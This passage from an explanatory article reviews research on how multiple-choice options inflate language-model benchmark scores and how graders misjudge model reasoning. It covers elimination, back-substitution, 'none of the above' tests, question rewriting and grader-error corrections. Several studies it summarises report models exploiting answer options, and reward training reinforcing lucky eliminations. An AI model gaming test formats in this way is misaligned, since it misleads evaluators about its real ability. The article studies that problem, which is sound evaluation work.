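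The distinction also affects justified accuracy, because some correct answers reached from the options alone would still count on a test that required valid reasoning. Such a test would accept "Trees are the only renewable resource on the list", which is a valid reason for the answer as well as a good way to guess it, but would reject "A car engine doesn't belong in a kitchen", which is only a way to guess.

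Skill at answering from the options alone could also add more to an ordinary score than blind guessing does. The model from the first section, which can work out 60% of four-option questions, scores 70% if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it instead guessed as well as GPT-5 did on ARC without the question, it would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.557, or about 82%. The true gain is probably smaller, because a model is likely to know less about the options in the questions it can't work out.

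## Working back from the options when the question is visible

A model that sees the question as well as the options can test the options against the problem. Here is an invented algebra question.

> For what value of *x* is √(*x* + 10) equal to *x* − 2?
>
> A) −1
> B) 1
> C) 6
> D) 14

Without the options, a solver would square both sides to get *x* + 10 = *x*² − 4*x* + 4, rearrange this to *x*² − 5*x* − 6 = 0, and find the solutions 6 and −1. Squaring can introduce false solutions, so both need checking. Putting −1 into the original equation gives 3 on the left and −3 on the right, which leaves 6.

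A solver who can see the options can find the answer by elimination. A square root is never negative, so *x* must be at least 2, which rules out A and B. At *x* = 14, the left side is √24, which isn't a whole number, while the right side is 12. That rules out D, so the answer must be C, even though the solver hasn't tested it.

Back-substitution means putting each option into the equation until one works, which requires arithmetic but no algebra. For *x* = 6, the left side is √16 = 4 and the right side is 6 − 2 = 4.

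Nearest-answer matching can lead a solver to the correct option despite a mistake. Suppose the solver wrongly expands (*x* − 2)² as *x*² − 4. The equation becomes *x*² − *x* − 14 = 0, whose positive solution is about 4.27. The closest option is 6, so the solver picks C and earns the point. On a free-response version, the same solver would answer 4.27 and earn nothing.

A grader who checked the reasoning could reasonably accept the elimination and the substitution, but not the false algebra. Researchers have measured how much the options help by removing all of them, or only the correct one, and scoring the answers again. These studies don't grade the reasoning, so they can explain a fall in justified accuracy only indirectly, by showing how many correct answers depended on the options.

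### Options before, after or never

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave models the same questions in several formats. The latest version of the study covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and several sets of mathematics problems.

| Format | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options never | Reasons and answers in its own words |
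| Options before | Sees the question and options together, then reasons and chooses |
| Options after | Reasons and answers in its own words, then sees the options and chooses |

In the options-after format, ordinary models had to choose a letter immediately, but reasoning models always write out their working, so they could reason a second time after seeing the options. The researchers also ran versions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

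Many multiple-choice questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. Removing these and other unsuitable questions cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Free-response benchmarks such as GSM8K had no options, so these had to be added, and most of the distractors were wrong answers from 60 open models. A program graded the answers in every format.

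The largest models gained the most from seeing the options first. In the first version of the study, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher in this format than without options. In the latest version, the gap is 30 to 40 points. Reasoning models generally gained more than other models.

Some of this gain comes from lucky guesses. To account for them, Raman and colleagues applied the blind-guessing formula from the first section to each model's free-response score. On four-option questions, a model that scores 50% without options gets a corrected score of 62.5%, which is what it would score with options if it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer. If it scores 85% with options, guessing accounts for 12.5 points of the 35-point gain. Reasoning models still tended to score higher with options than the corrected score predicts.

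Nearest-answer matching explains only part of the rest. Among questions that a reasoning model got right with the options but wrong without them, the correct option was the one closest to the model's wrong free-response answer in about 23% of cases. The share was 21% to 28% for three DeepSeek-R1 models, but 82% for Gemma 3 4B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B, which are smaller models without reasoning training.

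Elimination and substitution can't explain all of the other 77% or so. Reasoning models generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

A further comparison gives better evidence that seeing the options changes how a model works out its answer. The researchers combined each model's free-response and options-after results, counting a question as correct if the model got it right either way. If a model used the options only to match an answer it had already worked out, this combined score should be at least as high as its options-before score. It was lower for the three largest non-reasoning models, and the gap was wider for Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off in the second step.

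The generous scoring was necessary because models can make mistakes when matching an answer to an option. Qwen2.5-72B reached the correct answer and then chose a wrong option 40% of the time. The comparison is less useful for reasoning models whose reasoning couldn't be switched off, because they had two chances to solve the problem. Their combined scores were higher than their options-before scores, but they may still have been using the options.

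The summary of the version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds that making distractors harder does not reliably solve the problem, and that the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading guide to its mistake. This can happen when a model picks the option nearest the answer it calculated. On the gas question from the first section, a model that got 60 °C through some unrelated error might choose 54 °C, and a reader would then wrongly conclude that it had doubled the Celsius temperature.

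Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only questions whose answers a program can extract and check, which excludes essays and other open-ended work. Their experiments also measure how much the options help in total, but don't separate the effect of elimination from that of substitution.

### Removing the correct option

Another way to reduce this help is to replace the correct option with "none of the others". If the algebra question no longer lists 6, a solver using back-substitution has to test and reject every remaining value before choosing the new option. Nearest-answer matching fails because the option closest to 4.27 is now 1. But a solver who works out that *x* is 6 can see at once that it isn't listed.

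*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) made this change to MMLU and to a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. The 16 models lost between 10% and 93% of their original accuracy. These relative losses look larger than falls in percentage points. In the earlier version of the study, *None of the Others* (2025), the average relative loss on MMLU in English was 57%, while the average score fell by about 36 percentage points, from 66% to 30%.

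The researchers argue that memory is much less useful in this test because the new correct option has no connection with the subject of the question. However, the models also lost about 50% of their accuracy on the private, never-published questions, so memory of the exact questions can't be the main cause. Translation made almost no difference, with an average loss on MMLU of 57% in English and 58% in Spanish.

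Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method on 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. After a clinician checked that "none of the other answers" was correct in each changed question, 68 questions remained. Unlike the MMLU study, this one prompted all the models to write out their reasoning. The table shows the three models that both studies tested.

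| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, correct option removed | MedQA, original | MedQA, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85.3% | 48.5% |

On the medical questions, accuracy fell least for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, by 8.8 points, and most for Llama 3.3 70B, by 38.2 points. These estimates are rough because each question counts for about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall is 2.7 to 18.9 points.

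Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical problem hasn't changed, so a model that reasons through it should score the same. Their argument holds only if "none of the other answers" is clearly correct and the model is as willing to choose it as any other option, but either condition can fail.

### When "none of the above" is ambiguous

Some questions ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. If a question asks for the best first treatment and that treatment is removed from the options, a reasonable second choice may remain. A model that picks it has made a defensible choice, but the answer key marks it wrong.

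This problem is common. The clinician confirmed only 68 of the 100 altered medical questions. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) estimated that about 20% of MMLU questions ask for the best answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues excluded questions that already had options like "none of the above", but assumed that every remaining distractor was wrong. If a fifth of their MMLU questions were ambiguous, this could explain up to about 20 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 46-point fall.

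WiCkeD is a method for altering any multiple-choice benchmark while avoiding this problem. A classifier identifies best-answer questions, which are left unchanged. In the others, "none of the above" replaces an option chosen at random. On four-option questions, "none of the above" is then correct a quarter of the time, so always choosing it is no better than guessing, whereas it would have scored 100% in the MMLU and MedQA tests above.

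The 18 open models that Elhady and colleagues tested averaged 12.1 points lower on the altered benchmarks. That drop is smaller than the 36 points on MMLU above, but WiCkeD removes the correct answer from far fewer questions, about a quarter of those it alters when there are four options. If accuracy on the other questions didn't change, a 12-point drop overall would mean a drop of at least 48 points on that quarter.

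Training on reasoning seems to help. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.7 points, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 7.3. Having models write out their reasoning had mixed effects. On MMLU and related benchmarks, the average loss was 5.2 points with written reasoning and 5.6 without it, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and 14B lost less than 2 points with it, and GPT-4o lost 3.9.

### When models avoid "none of the above"

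GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 9% when "none of the others" was always the correct answer. Picking at random would have scored 25%, so the model must have been avoiding that option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from exams in their training data that this option is usually wrong. People have a similar tendency. Elhady and colleagues cite educational research in which "none of the above" lowered test takers' confidence and led them to avoid it even when it was right.

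A model may also answer a multiple-choice question by picking the best option available. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes this explanation after testing models on questions with only wrong options. A model that works this way could know the right answer, fail to find it among the options and choose the one that seems least wrong.

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models simple sums with two answer options, both wrong, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct answer anyway. GPT-4o never passed, although it scored 100% when one of the two options was correct.

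Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the time under the standard instructions but 99% when the prompt warned that the correct answer might be missing, so the failures had little to do with arithmetic. Training also mattered. The basic version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time, while a version trained further on human preferences passed only 16%. Góral and colleagues found that people had a similar tendency to follow bad instructions.

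This test is harsher than the others because none of the lettered options is correct and the model may reply only with a letter. It shows that instructions alone can make a model give a wrong answer to a problem it can solve.

Sometimes the written reasoning is better than the final choice. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in MMLU-Pro and in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. In one example, the model reasoned to "forest", which was no longer listed, and then chose "home". Reasoning and answer disagreed in 18% of responses to the original questions and 50% of responses to the altered ones. In such cases, a wrong answer is weak evidence of whether the model could reason through the problem.

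### Precision and recall

Raman and colleagues checked whether "none of the above" was simply an attractive distractor by measuring its precision (how often it was correct when the model chose it) and recall (how often the model chose it when it was correct). If it were an attractive distractor, models would choose it too often and precision would be low.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
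| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 85% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 21% | 36% |

The researchers point to DeepSeek-R1 70B, which was usually right when it chose "none of the above" but missed 42% of the cases where it was correct. The model therefore rarely chose that option when a listed answer was correct. Its low recall could mean that it couldn't solve those problems without seeing the answer, or that it solved them but tended to avoid "none of the above". We can't determine which from these two measures alone.

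Other models behaved differently. QwQ-32B, for example, was wrong about four times out of five when it chose "none of the above". The option seems to have distracted this model, so a fall in its score would be poor evidence that it had relied on the correct option.

### Rewriting questions without options

Free-response questions avoid the problems with "none of the above", but deleting the options from a multiple-choice question often doesn't produce a usable one. Liu and colleagues estimated that only 49% of a sample of MMLU-Pro questions and 44% of MMMU questions still worked without their options. Their method, ReVeL, uses a language model to rewrite the questions. For example, it turns "Goya created this work while" into a question about what professional position Goya held at the time.

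The table shows accuracy before and after rewriting.

| Model | MMMU, with options | MMMU, rewritten | MMLU-Pro, with options | MMLU-Pro, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 59.5% | 84.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 56.1% | 81.2% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 57.7% | 78.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.5% | 46.5% | 74.6% | 60.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.0% | 32.1% | 55.3% | 39.0% |

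The study reports that options inflate scores by up to 20 points. GPT-5 lost about that much on MMMU without them, but some open models lost more, including InternVL3-8B, which lost 27.9 points. Blind guessing explains little of the difference on MMLU-Pro. If GPT-5 guessed among ten options on every question it had failed in the rewritten version, its score would rise from 67.6% to 70.8%, still 14 points short of its score with options.

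Some of the drop in accuracy comes from stricter marking. When a question depended on its options, ReVeL kept them, asked the model to label each one true or false, and counted the answer as correct only if every label was right. About a fifth of the rewritten questions in both benchmarks took this form. In another benchmark, EMMA, half did, but GPT-5 lost only 6 points there, so stricter marking is probably not the main reason it lost more on other benchmarks.

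Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They made SimpleQA, a free-response benchmark of short factual questions, multiple-choice by listing each correct answer with five wrong options. Scores rose by more than blind guessing among six options would predict. Algebraic substitution can't explain this, because the questions ask for facts. Models may have recognised an answer they couldn't recall, or ruled out some of the wrong options.

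Training on multiple-choice questions can widen the gap. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-VL-7B for choosing the correct option, its multiple-choice score on MMMU rose from 51.6% to 56.4%, but its score on MMMU questions without options fell from 21.4% to 17.1%. Rewarding the correct letter also reinforces faulty eliminations that happen to reach it. Training on rewritten questions instead raised free-response accuracy by about six points across four benchmarks, with little or no loss on multiple-choice questions.

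### Small models that do better without options

Options don't help every model. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of medical questions. One version was the original multiple-choice question and another was free-response. The other five changed the labels or the position of the correct option, asked for all the incorrect options, or replaced the correct option with "none of the provided options". That last change caused the largest drop in accuracy for models of every size.

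Large models usually scored higher with options than without them, but small models often did better on the free-response version than on the altered multiple-choice ones. Raman and colleagues also found that small models tended to do worse when given the options. A plausible distractor can draw a weak model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. On the algebra question, −1 is a real solution of the squared equation, so a model that doesn't check for false solutions might choose −1 when it is listed as an option.

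The two formats require different marking. A language model matched free-response answers to the original options where it could, and a second model judged the rest. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these harder judgments and found about 81% fully correct, so lenient marking could account for some of the small models' advantage.

Cocchieri and colleagues also counted how often a model got all seven versions of a question right. They scored only the answers, so the count measures how stable a model's answers are rather than whether its reasoning is valid.

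| Model | Average accuracy across versions | Correct on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% |

Requiring correct answers on all seven versions of a question compounds the chance of a mistake, just as requiring several explanations does. If GPT-5 mini's mistakes on each version were independent, it would get all seven right only about 30% of the time. It actually did so 58% of the time, so its mistakes tended to fall on the same questions. Even so, nearly a third of its average accuracy came from questions it got wrong in at least one other version.

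## How grading errors change the size of the fall

An answer key is enough to compare answers across seven versions of a question, but a grader has to decide whether reasoning is valid, and graders sometimes reject sound reasoning or accept unsound reasoning. The measured fall in accuracy therefore reflects the grader's mistakes as well as those of the model that answered.

### Correcting for the grader

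Let *v* be the true soundness rate, the share of a model's correct answers whose reasoning really is valid. Let *s* be the chance that the grader passes sound reasoning, and *c* the chance that it catches unsound reasoning. The grader passes a share *s* of the sound solutions and also lets through a share 1 − *c* of the unsound ones, so the measured soundness rate is

*m* = *s* × *v* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *v*)

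If we know *s* and *c*, we can solve for the true rate:

*v* = (*m* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

Strict grading can produce a fall even when a model's reasoning is valid. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always with valid reasoning, but each solution has to pass four independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of valid solutions. Only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of its correct solutions pass all four, so its score drops by about 15 points because of grading errors alone.

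A lenient grader makes the fall look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader passes 98% of sound solutions but catches only 60% of unsound ones, and a model's reasoning is valid for half of its correct answers. The measured rate of valid reasoning among correct answers is then 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.69. If answer accuracy is 80%, the true fall is 40 points, but the measured fall is only about 25. Putting 0.69 into the second formula gives 0.29/0.58, which recovers the true rate of 50%.

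The same grader can make the fall look too large or too small, depending on how often the model's reasoning is sound. A grader that judges both sound and unsound reasoning correctly 90% of the time would measure 86% for a model whose reasoning is sound 95% of the time. The fall looks too large because wrong rejections outnumber missed flaws. For a model whose reasoning is sound only 5% of the time, the grader would measure 14%, and the fall would look too small because most of its errors would be missed flaws.

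The correction depends on accurate estimates of *s* and *c*. If a grader passes sound reasoning only slightly more often than unsound reasoning, *s* + *c* − 1 is close to zero, and small errors in the estimates produce much larger errors in *v*. Both rates also depend on the kinds of mistakes in the solutions. A grader that reliably spots a wrong sum may miss a skipped step, so the rates have to be estimated on solutions like the ones in the study.

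### How IneqMath tested its graders

Sheng and colleagues tested their graders on 80 solutions that people had already labelled. Their first grader, a single model that judged each solution as a whole, agreed poorly with the human labels. They then used a separate grader for each kind of flaw, which worked much better.

They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of passed solutions that are sound) with recall (the share of sound solutions that pass, which is *s*). The average F1 score was 0.93, but this includes a perfect score for the grader that checks only the final answer. The four reasoning checks averaged 0.91, and the arithmetic check scored lowest, at 0.80.

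Even an F1 score of 0.80 makes the arithmetic check look better than it is. When the researchers tried o3-mini for this check, it passed every solution and still scored 0.74. The counts below, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, are more informative. "Sound" here means free of the flaw being checked for.

| Flaw | Sound solutions passed | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
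| General conclusion from examples | 37 of 38 | 36 of 42 |
| Skipped or unjustified step | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Improper rounding | 40 of 41 | 37 of 39 |
| Arithmetic mistake | 46 of 47 | 10 of 32 |

(These counts assume that the published recall refers to sound solutions. If it referred to flawed ones, the arithmetic grader would have rejected 22 of 32 sound solutions, which is hard to square with the 7% of responses it flagged in the main test.)

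The arithmetic grader has to find each calculation in a solution before a program can check it. In one published failure, it found only one of the seven calculations it should have checked, so it never tested the line 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, where the total should be 2.0294. If it missed mistakes at the same rate in the main test, the share of responses with an arithmetic mistake was about 16% rather than the reported 6.8%.

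Results also depend heavily on which model does the grading. Sheng and colleagues gave the instructions for finding skipped steps to eight models. The table shows five of them, again with counts calculated from the published figures. The totals vary slightly, probably because some models gave no usable verdict on a few solutions.

| Grader | Sound solutions passed | Flawed solutions caught | All solutions passed |
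|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14 of 39 | 37 of 40 | 22% |
| o3 | 32 of 38 | 37 of 38 | 43% |
| o4-mini | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 40 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 79% |

About half of the solutions had no skipped steps. Grading the same solutions under the same instructions with GPT-4o mini would have put that share at 22%, and with GPT-4o at 79%. GPT-4.1 mini very closely matches the lenient grader in the example above. The researchers chose o4-mini because it came closest to the human labels, but they based that choice on the same 80 solutions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

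### The corrected IneqMath fall

These counts allow a rough correction. The average model's measured soundness rate on the multiple-choice questions was 14%. If the four checks err independently, about 91% of fully sound solutions pass all of them.

If the graders caught every unsound solution, the true soundness rate would be 0.14/0.91, or nearly 16%, and justified accuracy would rise from 5.5% to 6.1%. If they caught 95% of unsound solutions, the true soundness rate would be about 11%, lower than the measured one, because the unsound solutions they accepted would outnumber the sound ones they rejected.

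The sample is small, and one wrong rejection in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. If all four checks had that error rate, only 58% of sound solutions would pass, and the corrected justified accuracy would be 9.5%. The fall would still be more than 29 points, compared with the measured 33.5. Wrong rejections therefore can't explain most of the fall on IneqMath, if we accept its standard for what counts as a flaw.

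### Why a correct answer can hide a bad step

When the final answer is correct, a grader has to find any mistake in the reasoning without the clue that a wrong answer would provide. Justified accuracy depends on precisely these cases.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models notice flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer. In some cases they removed a necessary fact from the question. In others they deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded the resulting 1,001 solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

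Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the undamaged solutions, and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When the damaged solutions had correct answers, Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, GPT-5 51.6% and o1 25.2%. Newer models did much better, but even the best passed about one in six of these solutions.

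One explanation, suggested by the models' written reasoning, is that they often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. A strong solver can also fill in whatever the solution leaves out. One problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution goes from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to 25 miles between the stops without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 treated the omission as minor, inferring that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally."

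To test whether the final answer influenced the verdict, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had wrongly passed and added 1 to the answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, although the reasoning before the answer was unchanged. Replacing only the model's internal representation of the answer, without changing the text, had a similar effect. This is good evidence that a correct answer helps cause the leniency. It doesn't prove that the models noticed the original flaw once the answer was changed, because the altered answer is a new mistake that they could have caught instead.

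People are also affected, but less. In one test, 195 adults recruited online graded solutions to the easier problems. They caught 80.3% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with correct answers. They also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, so scores from untrained human graders would need correcting too.

### Models that grade their own reasoning

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested how well ten models judge reasoning they wrote themselves. The researchers asked each model to write an answer with a particular kind of rationale, such as a correct, flawed or incomplete one, and then to judge whether the result fitted that description. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

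When a model had been asked to write a flawed rationale for a wrong answer, agreement averaged 0.79. It fell to 0.58 when the answer was correct, so a correct answer seems to make flaws harder to detect, even for the model that wrote them. For incomplete rationales with correct answers, agreement was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Some of these failures may have come from the writing rather than the grading, since a model asked for an incomplete rationale may write a complete one by mistake.

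High agreement doesn't prove that the grading is good either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's self-agreement score with how often it repeated a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more also made more of these mistakes. The result is tentative because it covers only ten models, and the pattern did not hold across concepts within a single model. One simple explanation is that a model that misunderstands something may write the mistake and then approve it.

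IneqMath tested o4-mini and also used it as the grader for two of the four reasoning checks. o3 had a higher justified accuracy, so there is no sign that o4-mini gained much from grading its own answers. Still, a grader's values of *s* and *c* may differ when it grades its own work, and a single correction for every model would miss that difference.

### Grading one step at a time

Guo and colleagues built a grader called ParaStepVerifier for the Olympiad solutions that their human experts had reviewed. It splits each solution into steps and merges very short ones with their neighbours. A language model then judges whether each step follows from what came before, given the problem and the rest of the solution. Its instructions list the experts' error categories, except calculation mistakes. A solution passes only if every step passes.

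The researchers tested the step-by-step method and the list of errors separately and together. The table shows F1 scores for finding flawed solutions, so precision and recall here also refer to flawed solutions.

| Grading model | Whole solution | Steps only | Error list only | Steps and error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
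| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

For all three models, telling the grader what to look for helped more than splitting the solution into steps. With both changes, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Pro grading whole solutions, at about a tenth of the cost.

Experts found flaws in 88 of the solutions to the dataset's 146 questions with a definite answer, so a grader that rejected all 146 solutions would have an F1 score of 75%. The full test also includes 58 proofs, so 75% is only an approximate baseline, but a score of 83% may be a smaller achievement than it looks. F1 also doesn't give *s* and *c* separately, so we can't use it to correct a fall for grading errors.

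When solutions are graded step by step, grading errors lower the pass rate of long solutions more than short ones. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a fully sound five-step solution passes 90% of the time and a 13-step one only 77% of the time. Five steps is about the average in this dataset and 13 is the maximum. Models that write longer solutions would therefore seem to reason worse.

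Training a model to score individual steps does not remove the influence of a correct answer. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained this way. It caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with correct answers. When the flaw was a deleted step, it caught 49%. The remaining steps may all be true, and the model has no text to score for the missing one.

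### Grading against an expert's reasoning

A grader can also compare the model's reasoning with an expert's. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions with step-by-step reasoning written by medical experts. Twelve models answered the questions, and both experts and language-model graders scored the models' explanations from 0 to 1.

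Graders that did not see the experts' reasoning gave every model an average between 0.82 and 0.91, while the human experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Med42-70B, for example, received 0.45 from the experts, 0.82 from a grader without the experts' reasoning and 0.48 from one with it. A study that relied on graders without that reasoning would have missed most of the flaws and most of the differences between models.

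Giving graders the reference also helped them tell good explanations from bad ones. For individual questions, the correlation with the experts' scores was 0.68 to 0.87 with the reference and 0.01 to 0.27 without it. Grading took about five hours instead of 62. The grader still has to be capable enough to use the reference. Seven larger models gave one set of explanations average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave the same set average scores between 0.70 and 0.89.

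### Students' solutions and models' solutions

Graders may also mark some writers' work more accurately than others'. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in mathematics exams. Experts marked them using a rubric that gives points for each step. Four language models then marked the same solutions, given the rubric and a reference solution.

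The best model gave the same mark as the experts on 38% of the solutions. When a second person re-marked 50 of them, the two human marks matched 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The models differed from the experts by at least two points on 26% to 49% of the solutions.

The experts also marked 224 solutions that various models wrote for the same problems in the style of students. These marks matter more for studies of language models.

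| Grader | Same mark, students' work | Same mark, models' work | Off by two points or more, models' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

All four did better on models' work, so the 38% figure is too pessimistic for benchmarks. The difference also shows that a grader's accuracy on one kind of writing may not hold for another. Mao and colleagues used only 14 problems, and matching an exact mark is harder than deciding whether a solution passes, so these figures can't replace *s* and *c*.

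When Gemini 3 Pro was told to verify the students' work before marking it, the share of its marks that were off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

### Errors and omissions

So far, "flaw" has covered both errors and omissions. An error is a false statement or a step that doesn't follow. An omission is a step the writer left out, and that step may well be true. In the gas question from the first section, "27 °C is 310 kelvin" is an error. A solution that goes straight from "the gas starts at 300 kelvin" to "so it ends at 327 °C" contains no error, but it omits the doubling and the conversion back to Celsius.

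Graders can check an error against the facts, but a missing step is a flaw only if the solution was supposed to include it, so a rubric has to define in advance which steps are required. Under IneqMath's rubric for skipped steps, a solution can use simple algebra and well-known results such as the AM-GM inequality without proof, but it fails if it names an optimisation method without carrying it out or mentions a "numerical check" without giving the numbers. The models were given only the request for clear and rigorous steps, not the rubric, so some of their skipped steps may reflect a different standard for how much to write down.

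Even with a rubric, people find omissions hard to judge. Sun and colleagues gave human graders the same rubric and examples as the models, but the graders' accuracy was close to chance when the flaw was a missing step. Mao and colleagues examined 64 student solutions for which Gemini 3 Pro's grade was off by at least two points. In 20 of them, the main cause was a logical gap that the experts penalised more heavily than the model did. Another 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

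Some of the disagreement is about the grading standard rather than the solution. One circular argument in the study by Sun and colleagues concerns 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It consists of a pompous assertion that there must be 20 trucks, followed by the observation that 20 and its double make 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which the researchers counted as a failure. The argument never derives the 20, but it includes a correct check that 20 works. A teacher who accepts checking as a method could reasonably give it full marks too.

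Rubrics in medicine differ in the same way. Zhou and colleagues' MedThink-Bench gives credit for each of the expert's steps that appears in an explanation. In one example, a model named the wrong bacterium as the cause of a patient's pneumonia but earned two-thirds of the credit because it covered two of the expert's three steps. An explanation that includes every expected step and one false remark could get full marks on MedThink-Bench but fail by the standard Braun and colleagues set for medical students.

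## What a fall shows about a model's reasoning

A large fall in accuracy is often read as proof that a model chose its answers without sound reasoning. Some researchers build this reading into their labels. The annotation scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) classes any correct answer with invalid or irrelevant reasoning as a "lucky guess". The full argument has four premises:

1. The score falls when answers must come with valid reasoning.
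2. The grader judges the reasoning accurately.
3. Justifying an answer is no harder than finding it.
4. The written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

If all four premises are true, the model reached many of its correct answers without sound reasoning. The fall is easy to measure, but each of the other three premises can be false.

### How much luck can explain

The largest fall in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* is 45 points. The score must have started at 45% or higher to fall that far, so at most 55% of the answers were wrong. If the questions had four options, like those in GPQA, then by the formula given earlier luck explains at most 55/3, or about 18 points, and at least about 27 points must have another cause.

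Even this probably overstates the role of luck, because a model that starts at 45% and loses 45 points gives no valid reasoning at all. If the model started at 80%, luck would explain at most 7 points and leave 38 unexplained. A model that can rule out some options will guess correctly more often, but ruling them out takes either knowledge or a cue in the options.

### Errors that don't affect the answer

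Most of the fall in accuracy on IneqMath remained after correcting for graders' mistakes. A fall can be misleading even when the grader is right, because a solution can contain a real error and still give a good argument for its answer.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions to 79 free-response physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step. The researchers then looked at each error's role in the solution.

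| Where the error occurred | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In a line of thought that the model repaired or was only exploring | 8 |
| In an extra claim that the answer didn't depend on | 7 |
| In a calculation, without affecting the requested answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

In one of the last two solutions, the model had to count how many values in a physical system's spectrum lie below 14. Its argument that two of the values are identical was wrong, since they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, though, so the count was right.

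The models' answer accuracy was 65%. If any false step makes a solution invalid, justified accuracy is 55%, a fall of 10 points. If only an error in the supporting argument counts, the fall is less than one point.

These labels are uncertain. Physicists read 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all of them. One of the models, GPT-5.5, had written a third of the solutions. The physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author decided the final label for 16 of the 24 solutions above.

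Yeadon and colleagues also didn't count a plausible but unproved claim as an error. The grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) call for rejecting a proof for any gap or unjustified claim. More of the 154 solutions would probably fail by that much stricter standard.

### Finding an answer and justifying it

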